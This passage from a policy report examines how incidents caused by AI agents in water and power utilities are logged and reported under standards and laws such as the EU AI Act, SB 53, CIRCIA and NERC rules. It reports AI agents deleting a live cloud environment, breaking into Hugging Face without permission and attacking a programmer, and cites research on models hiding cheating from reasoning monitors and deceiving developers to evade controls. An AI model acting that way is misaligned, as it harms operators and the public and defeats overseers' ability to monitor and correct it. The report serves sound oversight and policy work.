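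A canary would help little with the chlorine incident if the agent stopped at 02:15 and never came back, because someone has to place the canary before the agent reads it. A utility could prepare by putting unique codes in its manuals and screens. If a stranger's agent read them, the codes might later turn up in a vendor's logs. But someone would have to guess which vendors to ask, and those vendors would have to keep their logs and search them honestly. The method does not cover agents whose owners run the model on their own computers.

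### Guidance and draft standards

The research proposals focus on agents, while most official documents start from industrial equipment or AI systems in general. The 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC comes closest to combining the two approaches. It recommends giving AI a separate identity, logging the inputs and outputs of AI components, and keeping records suitable for forensic analysis. However, its worked example of monitoring is a model that predicts maintenance needs and can only read plant data, and an agent that changes settings needs a more detailed trace.

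The same guidance, which is voluntary, might have prevented the chlorine incident. Its preferred designs send data from the plant to an AI system without giving that system standing access to the plant. It also advises against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved. Under that advice, the agent could have recommended a lower setpoint, but the engineer would have had to enter it.

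The US standards agency NIST published a forensics framework for operational technology in June 2022. It gives operators a procedure for escalating and investigating an incident, and techniques for examining industrial equipment. The framework is voluntary. It also predates today's AI agents, so an investigator could follow it and preserve the controller's memory correctly without knowing to ask an AI vendor for an agent trace.

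Only the electricity sector has a binding standard for network monitoring. In June 2025 the federal energy regulator FERC approved a NERC standard that requires many grid operators to monitor traffic inside their control networks, look for anomalies and protect the data they keep about those anomalies. The first compliance deadline is October 2028. A similar rule for water utilities might not reveal the chlorine change, because a command from an engineer's session to a controller is normal traffic and the standard requires companies to keep data mainly about activity they judge anomalous.

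The international work on AI logs is less advanced. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard on AI system logging, describes log entries that can contain a time, a source, an event type and the data itself. The source could be the agent, which would answer the supervisor's first question. Providers would choose which events to log according to risk, and would have to explain their choices. A provider who underestimates an agent's risk will probably also log too little about it. Some flexibility is still reasonable in a standard meant to cover systems from chatbots to factory robots, and ISO/IEC concedes that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the standard had reached the final-draft stage but was not finished.

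A companion European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment in May 2026 and is meant to support the AI Act. Where harm could be irreversible, it would sensibly require providers to keep logs until people could identify the harm and attribute it. Its definition of an event also includes an expected change that fails to occur, which would cover FirstEnergy's alarms going silent in 2003.

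CEN defines traceability for the purposes of the AI Act as being able to check from the logs that a system matched the approved version and stayed within its intended purpose. If the chlorine agent's purpose was to manage chemical use, it could pass that test even though it lowered the setpoint too far, because it was the approved version doing its intended job. The supervisor would still need to know why it made that change.

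| Document | Status | Most useful for | Main gap in the chlorine example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and ASD's ACSC | Voluntary guidance, December 2025 | Separate AI identity | Little detail on agent traces |
| NIST forensics framework | Voluntary guidance, June 2022 | Evidence from industrial equipment | Predates today's agents |
| NERC network monitoring | Binding for many grid operators, with deadlines from October 2028 | Unusual traffic | Excludes water; the command looked normal |
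| ISO/IEC | Final draft as of June 2026 | Common log structure | Provider decides which events matter |
| CEN | Draft, out for comment since May 2026 | Retention | Tests conformity more than cause |

A utility that wanted all eight additions would have to combine several of these documents and add the details of agent traces from the research papers.

### Limits of better records

Many plants run controllers that are decades old and record very little. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that older equipment often lacks standard data formats and computing power. Replacing every controller to log AI agents would be far too expensive, but a utility could make agents send all their commands through one gateway. The gateway would check the agent's identity and permissions, request approval where necessary, and record each command before passing it on. Thapa and colleagues recommend similar controls under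 the name "bounded deployment". The gateway would miss an unapproved agent that bypassed it through an engineer's remote session, unless the utility also closed that route.

The AI vendor may hold the most informative part of the trace, including reasoning that its customers never see. A contract can require the vendor to preserve these records after an incident, but a utility may have good reason to want less stored. Ezell and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic offered some customers agreements under which they normally kept no data. A water company might choose such an agreement to protect its plans from a breach at the vendor. It would then need to keep its own trace, because the vendor would have nothing to give investigators.

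Confidentiality also limits what the utility can publish. A full trace of the chlorine agent might include network diagrams, controller addresses and alarm limits, which would help the next attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues consider an attacker who provokes an incident so that a compulsory report will reveal confidential information. They suggest keeping detailed evidence for investigators and publishing only broad categories, each with enough incidents to conceal any one organisation. This is sensible, but outside forecasters would learn that an agent had changed a setpoint and might never learn why.

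Even complete records may not let investigators repeat the event exactly. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same inputs can produce different actions. The vendor may also have changed or retired the model. If the original version is still available, investigators can run it many times in a simulated plant, with both the faulty and the correct sensor readings. If, for example, it lowered the setpoint in 30 of 200 runs with the faulty reading of 1.9 and in 2 of 200 with the correct reading of 0.9, the faulty sensor would have raised the chance of the error from about 1% to 15%. Those results could not prove that the sensor caused the error that night. Zero errors in 200 runs would not rule out the agent as a cause, since the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

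The agent's own explanation needs similar caution. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so an agent might write "chlorine in the town is too high, so I will reduce the dose". Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that such reasoning does not always reflect what produced the answer. They also cite an OpenAI study in which a model's written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a test. The same study showed that penalising such reasoning in training could teach models to hide their misbehaviour. Investigators should therefore treat the sentence about the town's chlorine as a useful lead to test. If they correct the reading from the town and the agent lowers the setpoint just as often, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

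## Reporting rules for AI incidents in infrastructure

A utility may have complete records of its AI agents and still have no duty to show those records to anyone. Two incidents can test the rules. In the first, an agent deletes the environment of a live cloud service and causes a 13-hour outage, as Kiro did at Amazon. In the second, an agent lowers the chlorine setpoint at a water plant to an unsafe level, and the night operator restores it before anyone is harmed. Suppose both companies have good logs and know that an agent made the change.

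The main AI laws would not require either company to report its incident. Rules about outages or cyberattacks could require a report on some versions of the cloud outage, but the report would not have to mention AI.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Do near misses count? | Must the report mention AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk AI system, to a national authority | 2 to 15 days | No | Yes |
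| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only some cases of deception by a model | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models, to a new state office | 72 hours | As in California | Yes |
| CIRCIA, the US cyber-incident law (proposed rule) | Infrastructure company, to CISA | 72 hours | No | No |
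| US Energy Department's form DOE-417 | Utility or grid operator, to the department | 1 or 6 hours for most emergencies | Only suspected attacks | No |
| NERC's event report | Grid company, to NERC | About a day | Mostly not | No |

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, normally the company that developed it, to report serious incidents. *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, lists the outcomes that make an incident serious, including death, serious harm to health and "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Providers have two days to report such a disruption, ten days for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents, according to AI CERTs, a training company.

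"Irreversible" is a strange test for infrastructure, because operators nearly always restore service. The cloud outage lasted 13 hours. Even the 2003 blackout, which lasted up to four days, might not count as an irreversible disruption, although any deaths it caused would count separately.

The type of system is another obstacle to reporting. In infrastructure, the Act mainly treats AI as high-risk if its provider intends it to be a safety component, for example in water supply or critical digital infrastructure. A general coding agent would not normally qualify, and neither would an agent that an engineer started using without telling anyone. But a utility that gave a general-purpose agent a safety role could legally become its provider and take on the reporting duty.

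The Act's approach to causes is much better. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, and it includes indirect causes. By that test, Kiro's decision to delete the environment was a cause of Amazon's outage even though the engineer's permissions were too broad. The guidance also interprets "malfunction" broadly, and Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gives downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples. So a company could not easily avoid reporting by blaming the user, though in these two cases it would not need to blame the user to avoid reporting.

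The duty's start date is also unclear. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave it as August 2026. An amendment then postponed most obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

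According to White & Case, the delay applies only to Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its date apparently did not change. But Chapter III contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and until those rules apply, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. Few reports are therefore likely before December 2027.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This duty uses the same definition of a serious incident, so it would not cover the two test events either.

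The EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, would be more useful for the cloud outage because it covers events that make a service unavailable, whether or not anyone attacked it. A cloud provider with European customers would probably have to give an early warning within 24 hours, then a fuller notification, and about a month later a final report that includes the likely root cause. An honest account of the root cause would mention the agent, though the law does not specifically require companies to say whether AI was involved. Reporting near misses under NIS2 is voluntary.

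### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop frontier models. It does not require the utilities and cloud companies that use the models to report anything, although members of the public may send in reports.

The law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or injury, either because someone stole or tampered with a model or because its developer lost control of it. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Both test events fall far below these thresholds.

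The remaining kind is deception by a model, which Gomez and colleagues identify as the only trigger in SB 53 that does not require confirmed harm. The model has to deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the agent at the water plant had hidden its change from the night operator, it would have deceived the utility, not the developer. The developer might therefore have no duty to report behaviour that would greatly worry other utilities.

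New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments this year, its definitions largely follow California's. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than California's, which would help in a catastrophe, but it does not apply to incidents outside those definitions.

### The American cyber-incident law

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, in 2022. CISA proposed a detailed rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

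The text of the final rule is not public, and *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, says it is unclear how far CISA changed the proposal. The proposed version would require an infrastructure company to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred. Losing the ability to deliver a service could count as substantial, so a 13-hour outage might qualify because of its effects.

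Whether companies would have to report an AI incident depends partly on its cause. Covington's *CISA Proposes Rules for Critical Infrastructure Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) quotes the proposed definition, which covers an incident only if it jeopardises a computer system "without lawful authority". An AI agent that uses an engineer's permissions to do a job the engineer assigned probably has that authority. CISA (2024) gives a similar example of an outage that companies would not have to report, caused by a contractor who accidentally misconfigures a device while doing authorised work.

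Under CISA's treatment of uncertainty, the government would learn less about outages when companies are better at identifying the cause. A company that does not yet know what caused an outage would have to report it if it reasonably believed that somebody might have acted without authority. A company that knew the cause would have to report only if somebody had in fact acted without authority. Suppose two cloud companies have the same outage. The one with poor logs suspects an intruder and reports. The one with an excellent agent trace sees within an hour that its own agent deleted the environment, and has nothing to report.

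That boundary makes sense for a law meant to catch attackers, but it will be hard to apply to agents. If the water plant's agent had permission to change the setpoint but ignored an explicit instruction not to, it is debatable whether the agent acted with lawful authority. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are an easier case, because Hugging Face had given them no permission.

The setpoint change would also fail to qualify because CISA interprets the law as covering only incidents that actually have one of the listed effects. An attack that a firewall stops in time does not count. An increase in danger can itself be an effect, though. One of CISA's examples is a cyber incident that significantly increases the chance of releasing a hazardous material used to purify water. A utility might therefore have to report an intruder who nearly caused a chlorine leak, but it would not have to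 report its own agent for briefly reducing the dose.

CISA's voluntary form would also be a poor fit for AI incidents. Mascellino reports that the version released in November includes a question about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A utility that wanted to report the chlorine incident might have to call the agent an insider threat, which would suggest a disloyal employee.

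American drinking-water rules apply whatever caused a problem, but they concern the quality of the water. A plant that treats river or lake water must tell its state regulator by the end of the next business day if the chlorine in water leaving the plant falls below 0.2 milligrams per litre. In the example, the chlorine level fell just below 0.6, so the plant would have nothing to report.

### What the electricity forms record

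The two incidents need small changes to fit the electricity rules. Suppose an agent at a power company switches off part of a local network, leaving 60,000 customers without power for 13 hours. At another company, an agent sets a generator's voltage too high, and an operator corrects the setting within minutes.

The company would certainly have to report the power cut. The Energy Department's emergency form, DOE-417, is due within six hours if more than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour or longer, and within one hour for some events, such as an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes or more. These triggers depend on the effect, so the company cannot avoid reporting by disputing what the agent did. The voltage error would not meet any of these thresholds.

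A cloud outage would matter to grid regulators only if it affected the grid. For example, NERC requires a report when a control centre completely loses its ability to monitor or control its part of the grid for 30 minutes.

Recent versions of DOE-417 list causes to tick, including weather, equipment failures, physical attacks, cyber events, operator actions, "unknown" and "other", but not AI systems. "Cyber event" sounds closest, but the form's instructions define it in terms of unauthorised access. "Operator action" might seem natural if an AI agent had worked through an operator's account. A careful company could tick "other" and explain the AI's role in the narrative, but nothing on the form would prompt it to.

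NERC has more detailed codes for use after an investigation. Its cause-coding system has broad groups for design, equipment, individual human performance, management, communication and training, each divided into finer codes. Investigators can give one event several codes, so they could record the agent's choice as a software failure, which comes under equipment, and its excessive permissions as a management failure. Both codes would be defensible, but neither would turn up in a search of the database for AI agents.

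NERC's separate database of transmission outages has a category for human error, which covers incorrect actions traceable to a company's employees or contractors. If an employee started an AI agent, the agent's mistake is arguably traceable to that employee. In the electricity sector, an agent's action would therefore likely be recorded as either human error or a software fault, depending on who filled in the form.

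Recording agents' errors as human errors could mislead managers even if nobody were trying to hide anything. For example, a company's recorded human errors might rise from 40 to 50 a year after it introduces agents. If agents made 15 of those 50, people's errors would have fallen to 35. The company might retrain its staff when it should be checking its agents' permissions.

NERC also requires companies to report cyber security incidents, including some failed attempts. But the requirement covers only malicious acts and suspicious events, so a known mistake by a company's own agent would not count.

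Across all these rules, the two events would fare as follows:

| Rule | 13-hour outage | Setpoint restored before harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No report; service was restored and a coding agent is not normally high-risk | No report; no serious harm |
| NIS2 | Probably a report, with the agent perhaps named as root cause | Voluntary |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No report; far below the thresholds | No report |
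| CIRCIA (proposed rule) | Report only if the company suspects someone acted without authority | No report |
| DOE-417 | Report if enough customers lose power; no AI category | No report |
| NERC | Report if the effect on the grid is large enough; no AI code | No report |

### Ortega's national incident regime

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that the United States regulate frontier AI more like nuclear power and aviation. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

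This definition does not depend on harm. Ortega points out that nuclear rules already work this way. In 2024 the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut notified the NRC because a secondary containment structure, meant to hold in radioactive material during an accident, had not worked for eight hours. There was no sign that the reactor would melt down.

Ortega works through an example of an attack on the electricity grid. A developer has claimed that its model's safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. It then discovers that someone has used the model to write convincing fraudulent messages to grid employees, presumably as a first step towards taking down the grid. The discovery weakens the claim, so the developer calls the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid company, checks that the attack has not yet gone ahead and passes the attacker's details to the police.

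Twenty days after the report, the agency begins a deeper investigation, obtains the attacker's full exchanges with the model, and finds a new method of bypassing the safeguards. It then requires the developer, and any others with the same gap, to consider this kind of attack in their national security cases. Developers must also test new models against similar methods before release. In the example, the attempt causes no outage, but every developer learns from it. A real agency might not pass on the lesson so reliably. The NRC investigated the stuck valve at Davis-Besse but did not warn other reactor owners before Three Mile Island.

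The regime works best in cases like this example, because a developer can see how people misuse its model. The setpoint change would be harder to catch, because the developer of the water plant's agent might see an ordinary request to adjust a number and never learn that the number was unsafe. Ortega acknowledges that the regime may also need a way for customers to report incidents. Without one, it would probably miss most mistakes that agents make inside utilities.

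Whether an event counts also depends on what the developer claims. If the developer claims in its national security case that the model will not take harmful actions its users did not ask for, the deletion of a live cloud service might weaken that claim, but the deletion is irrelevant if the case covers only weapons and cyberattacks. Developers would therefore have a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and require some broad claims. That would help, but the proposal does not specify how much an event must weaken a claim before it counts.

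### Criteria for international escalation

Gomez and colleagues looked at a later decision, whether an incident in one country should concern others. Their framework has eight criteria, some of which can send an incident straight to a decision:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it outside the framework's scope?
3. Did it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model or a developer's loss of control?
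4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents?
5. What harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Could it spread across borders?
7. Did it do irreversible damage with effects in other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

An incident ends up in one of three groups. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. The team applied the criteria to ten incidents:

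| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | AI-assisted spying by a state-backed group; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; false material planted in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting; a developer's alleged failure to warn police about a violent user |

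The criteria worked best when the harm was sudden and severe and AI's part in it was clear. They worked less well for harm that builds up from many small events. One image generator produced about 6,700 sexual deepfakes an hour at its peak, but no single image reached the severity threshold. The fourth criterion solved this by letting assessors treat incidents with the same cause as a single incident. It would be just as useful for infrastructure. If one model lowered chlorine setpoints at 40 water plants, each utility might see only a minor error, much as each reactor owner saw only its own stuck valve before Three Mile Island.

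The test is only indirect evidence about infrastructure because none of the ten incidents was an outage or a mistake by an AI system controlling equipment. The same team designed the criteria and judged the results, and it concedes that other assessors might have decided some cases differently.

By my reading of the criteria,

 the cloud outage would probably lead to an alert at most, since it was neither severe nor a loss of control by the developer. The setpoint change could lead to an alert as a near miss if other plants used the same agent. But the first criterion would exclude it if the plant's records named only the engineer. The ricin plot ended up in the "discard" group with AI's involvement unconfirmed, and many infrastructure incidents would start out in the same position.

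### Objections to wider reporting

An agency that receives too many reports may overlook the important ones, and CISA defended its threshold partly as a way to keep companies from reporting minor incidents. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that agents at 500 utilities each make 1,000 changes a month, that operators reverse 2% of these, and that one in 20 of the reversed changes was dangerous. Reporting every change would produce 500,000 reports a month, of which 500 would concern dangerous changes. Reporting only reversals would produce 10,000. Reporting only reversals that followed a safety alarm might produce 1,000, covering 400 of the 500 dangerous changes.

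The last option resembles the reporting trigger for driverless cars, which depends on whether automation was in use, regardless of fault. A utility would report if an agent had been able to change settings shortly before a safety alarm or a serious outage. Both test events would qualify, and nobody would have to determine the cause before reporting. As with driverless cars, each report would show only that AI was active, not that it had failed.

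Gomez and colleagues suggest another way to control the volume of reports, borrowed from banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. Utilities could likewise count how often operators reverse changes made by their AI agents and report an unusual rise. This would work only if all utilities counted reversals the same way.

Secrecy is harder to fix, because detailed reports could help attackers. The Energy Department protects the narrative part of DOE-417, California exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law, and companies can ask for similar protection when they report to CISA. Regulators may therefore learn from an incident that insurers and forecasters don't hear about. California's emergency services office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, and NERC already publishes lessons from grid events without naming the companies.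 Forecasters could use such summaries to learn how often AI agents cause problems.

Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. A utility that named its AI agent as a cause might lose a lawsuit and its insurance cover. CIRCIA limits how regulators can use a report against the company that filed it. Regulators can still use reports to justify rules for a whole sector, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Proposes Sweeping Cyber Incident Reporting for U.S. Companies*. That seems a fair compromise, since it lets regulators act on the warnings they receive. The article also says that CISA could subpoena companies that failed to report and refer them to the Attorney General.

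Employees who report incidents also need protection. American aviation has had a confidential reporting scheme since 1976. Pilots send reports to NASA, which does not regulate them and which removes their names. The FAA will usually waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. A similar scheme would suit the engineer who used an unapproved agent at the water plant and would otherwise have good reason to keep quiet. It would not cover serious or deliberate wrongdoing, and it depends on employees trusting the promise of confidentiality and leniency.

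Utilities' most immediate complaint is duplicate reporting. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes how one cyber incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. According to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), White House cyber director Sean Cairncross replied that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements. NERC already accepts the Energy Department's form in place of its own.

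Removing duplicate reports could also remove the only report that has to mention AI. Where a provider already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The draft guidance addresses the Act's overlap with other laws, including NIS2, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73*. If NIS2 counts as equivalent, a disruption at a water company might lead only to the more general NIS2 report.

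Adding one question to the existing forms would be much cheaper than creating another reporting regime. The question could be whether an AI system had changed or recommended a setting before the event, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. NERC could add a matching cause code. These changes would reveal agents' involvement in outages that companies already have to report, but would not cover the chlorine incident, which falls below every reporting threshold.
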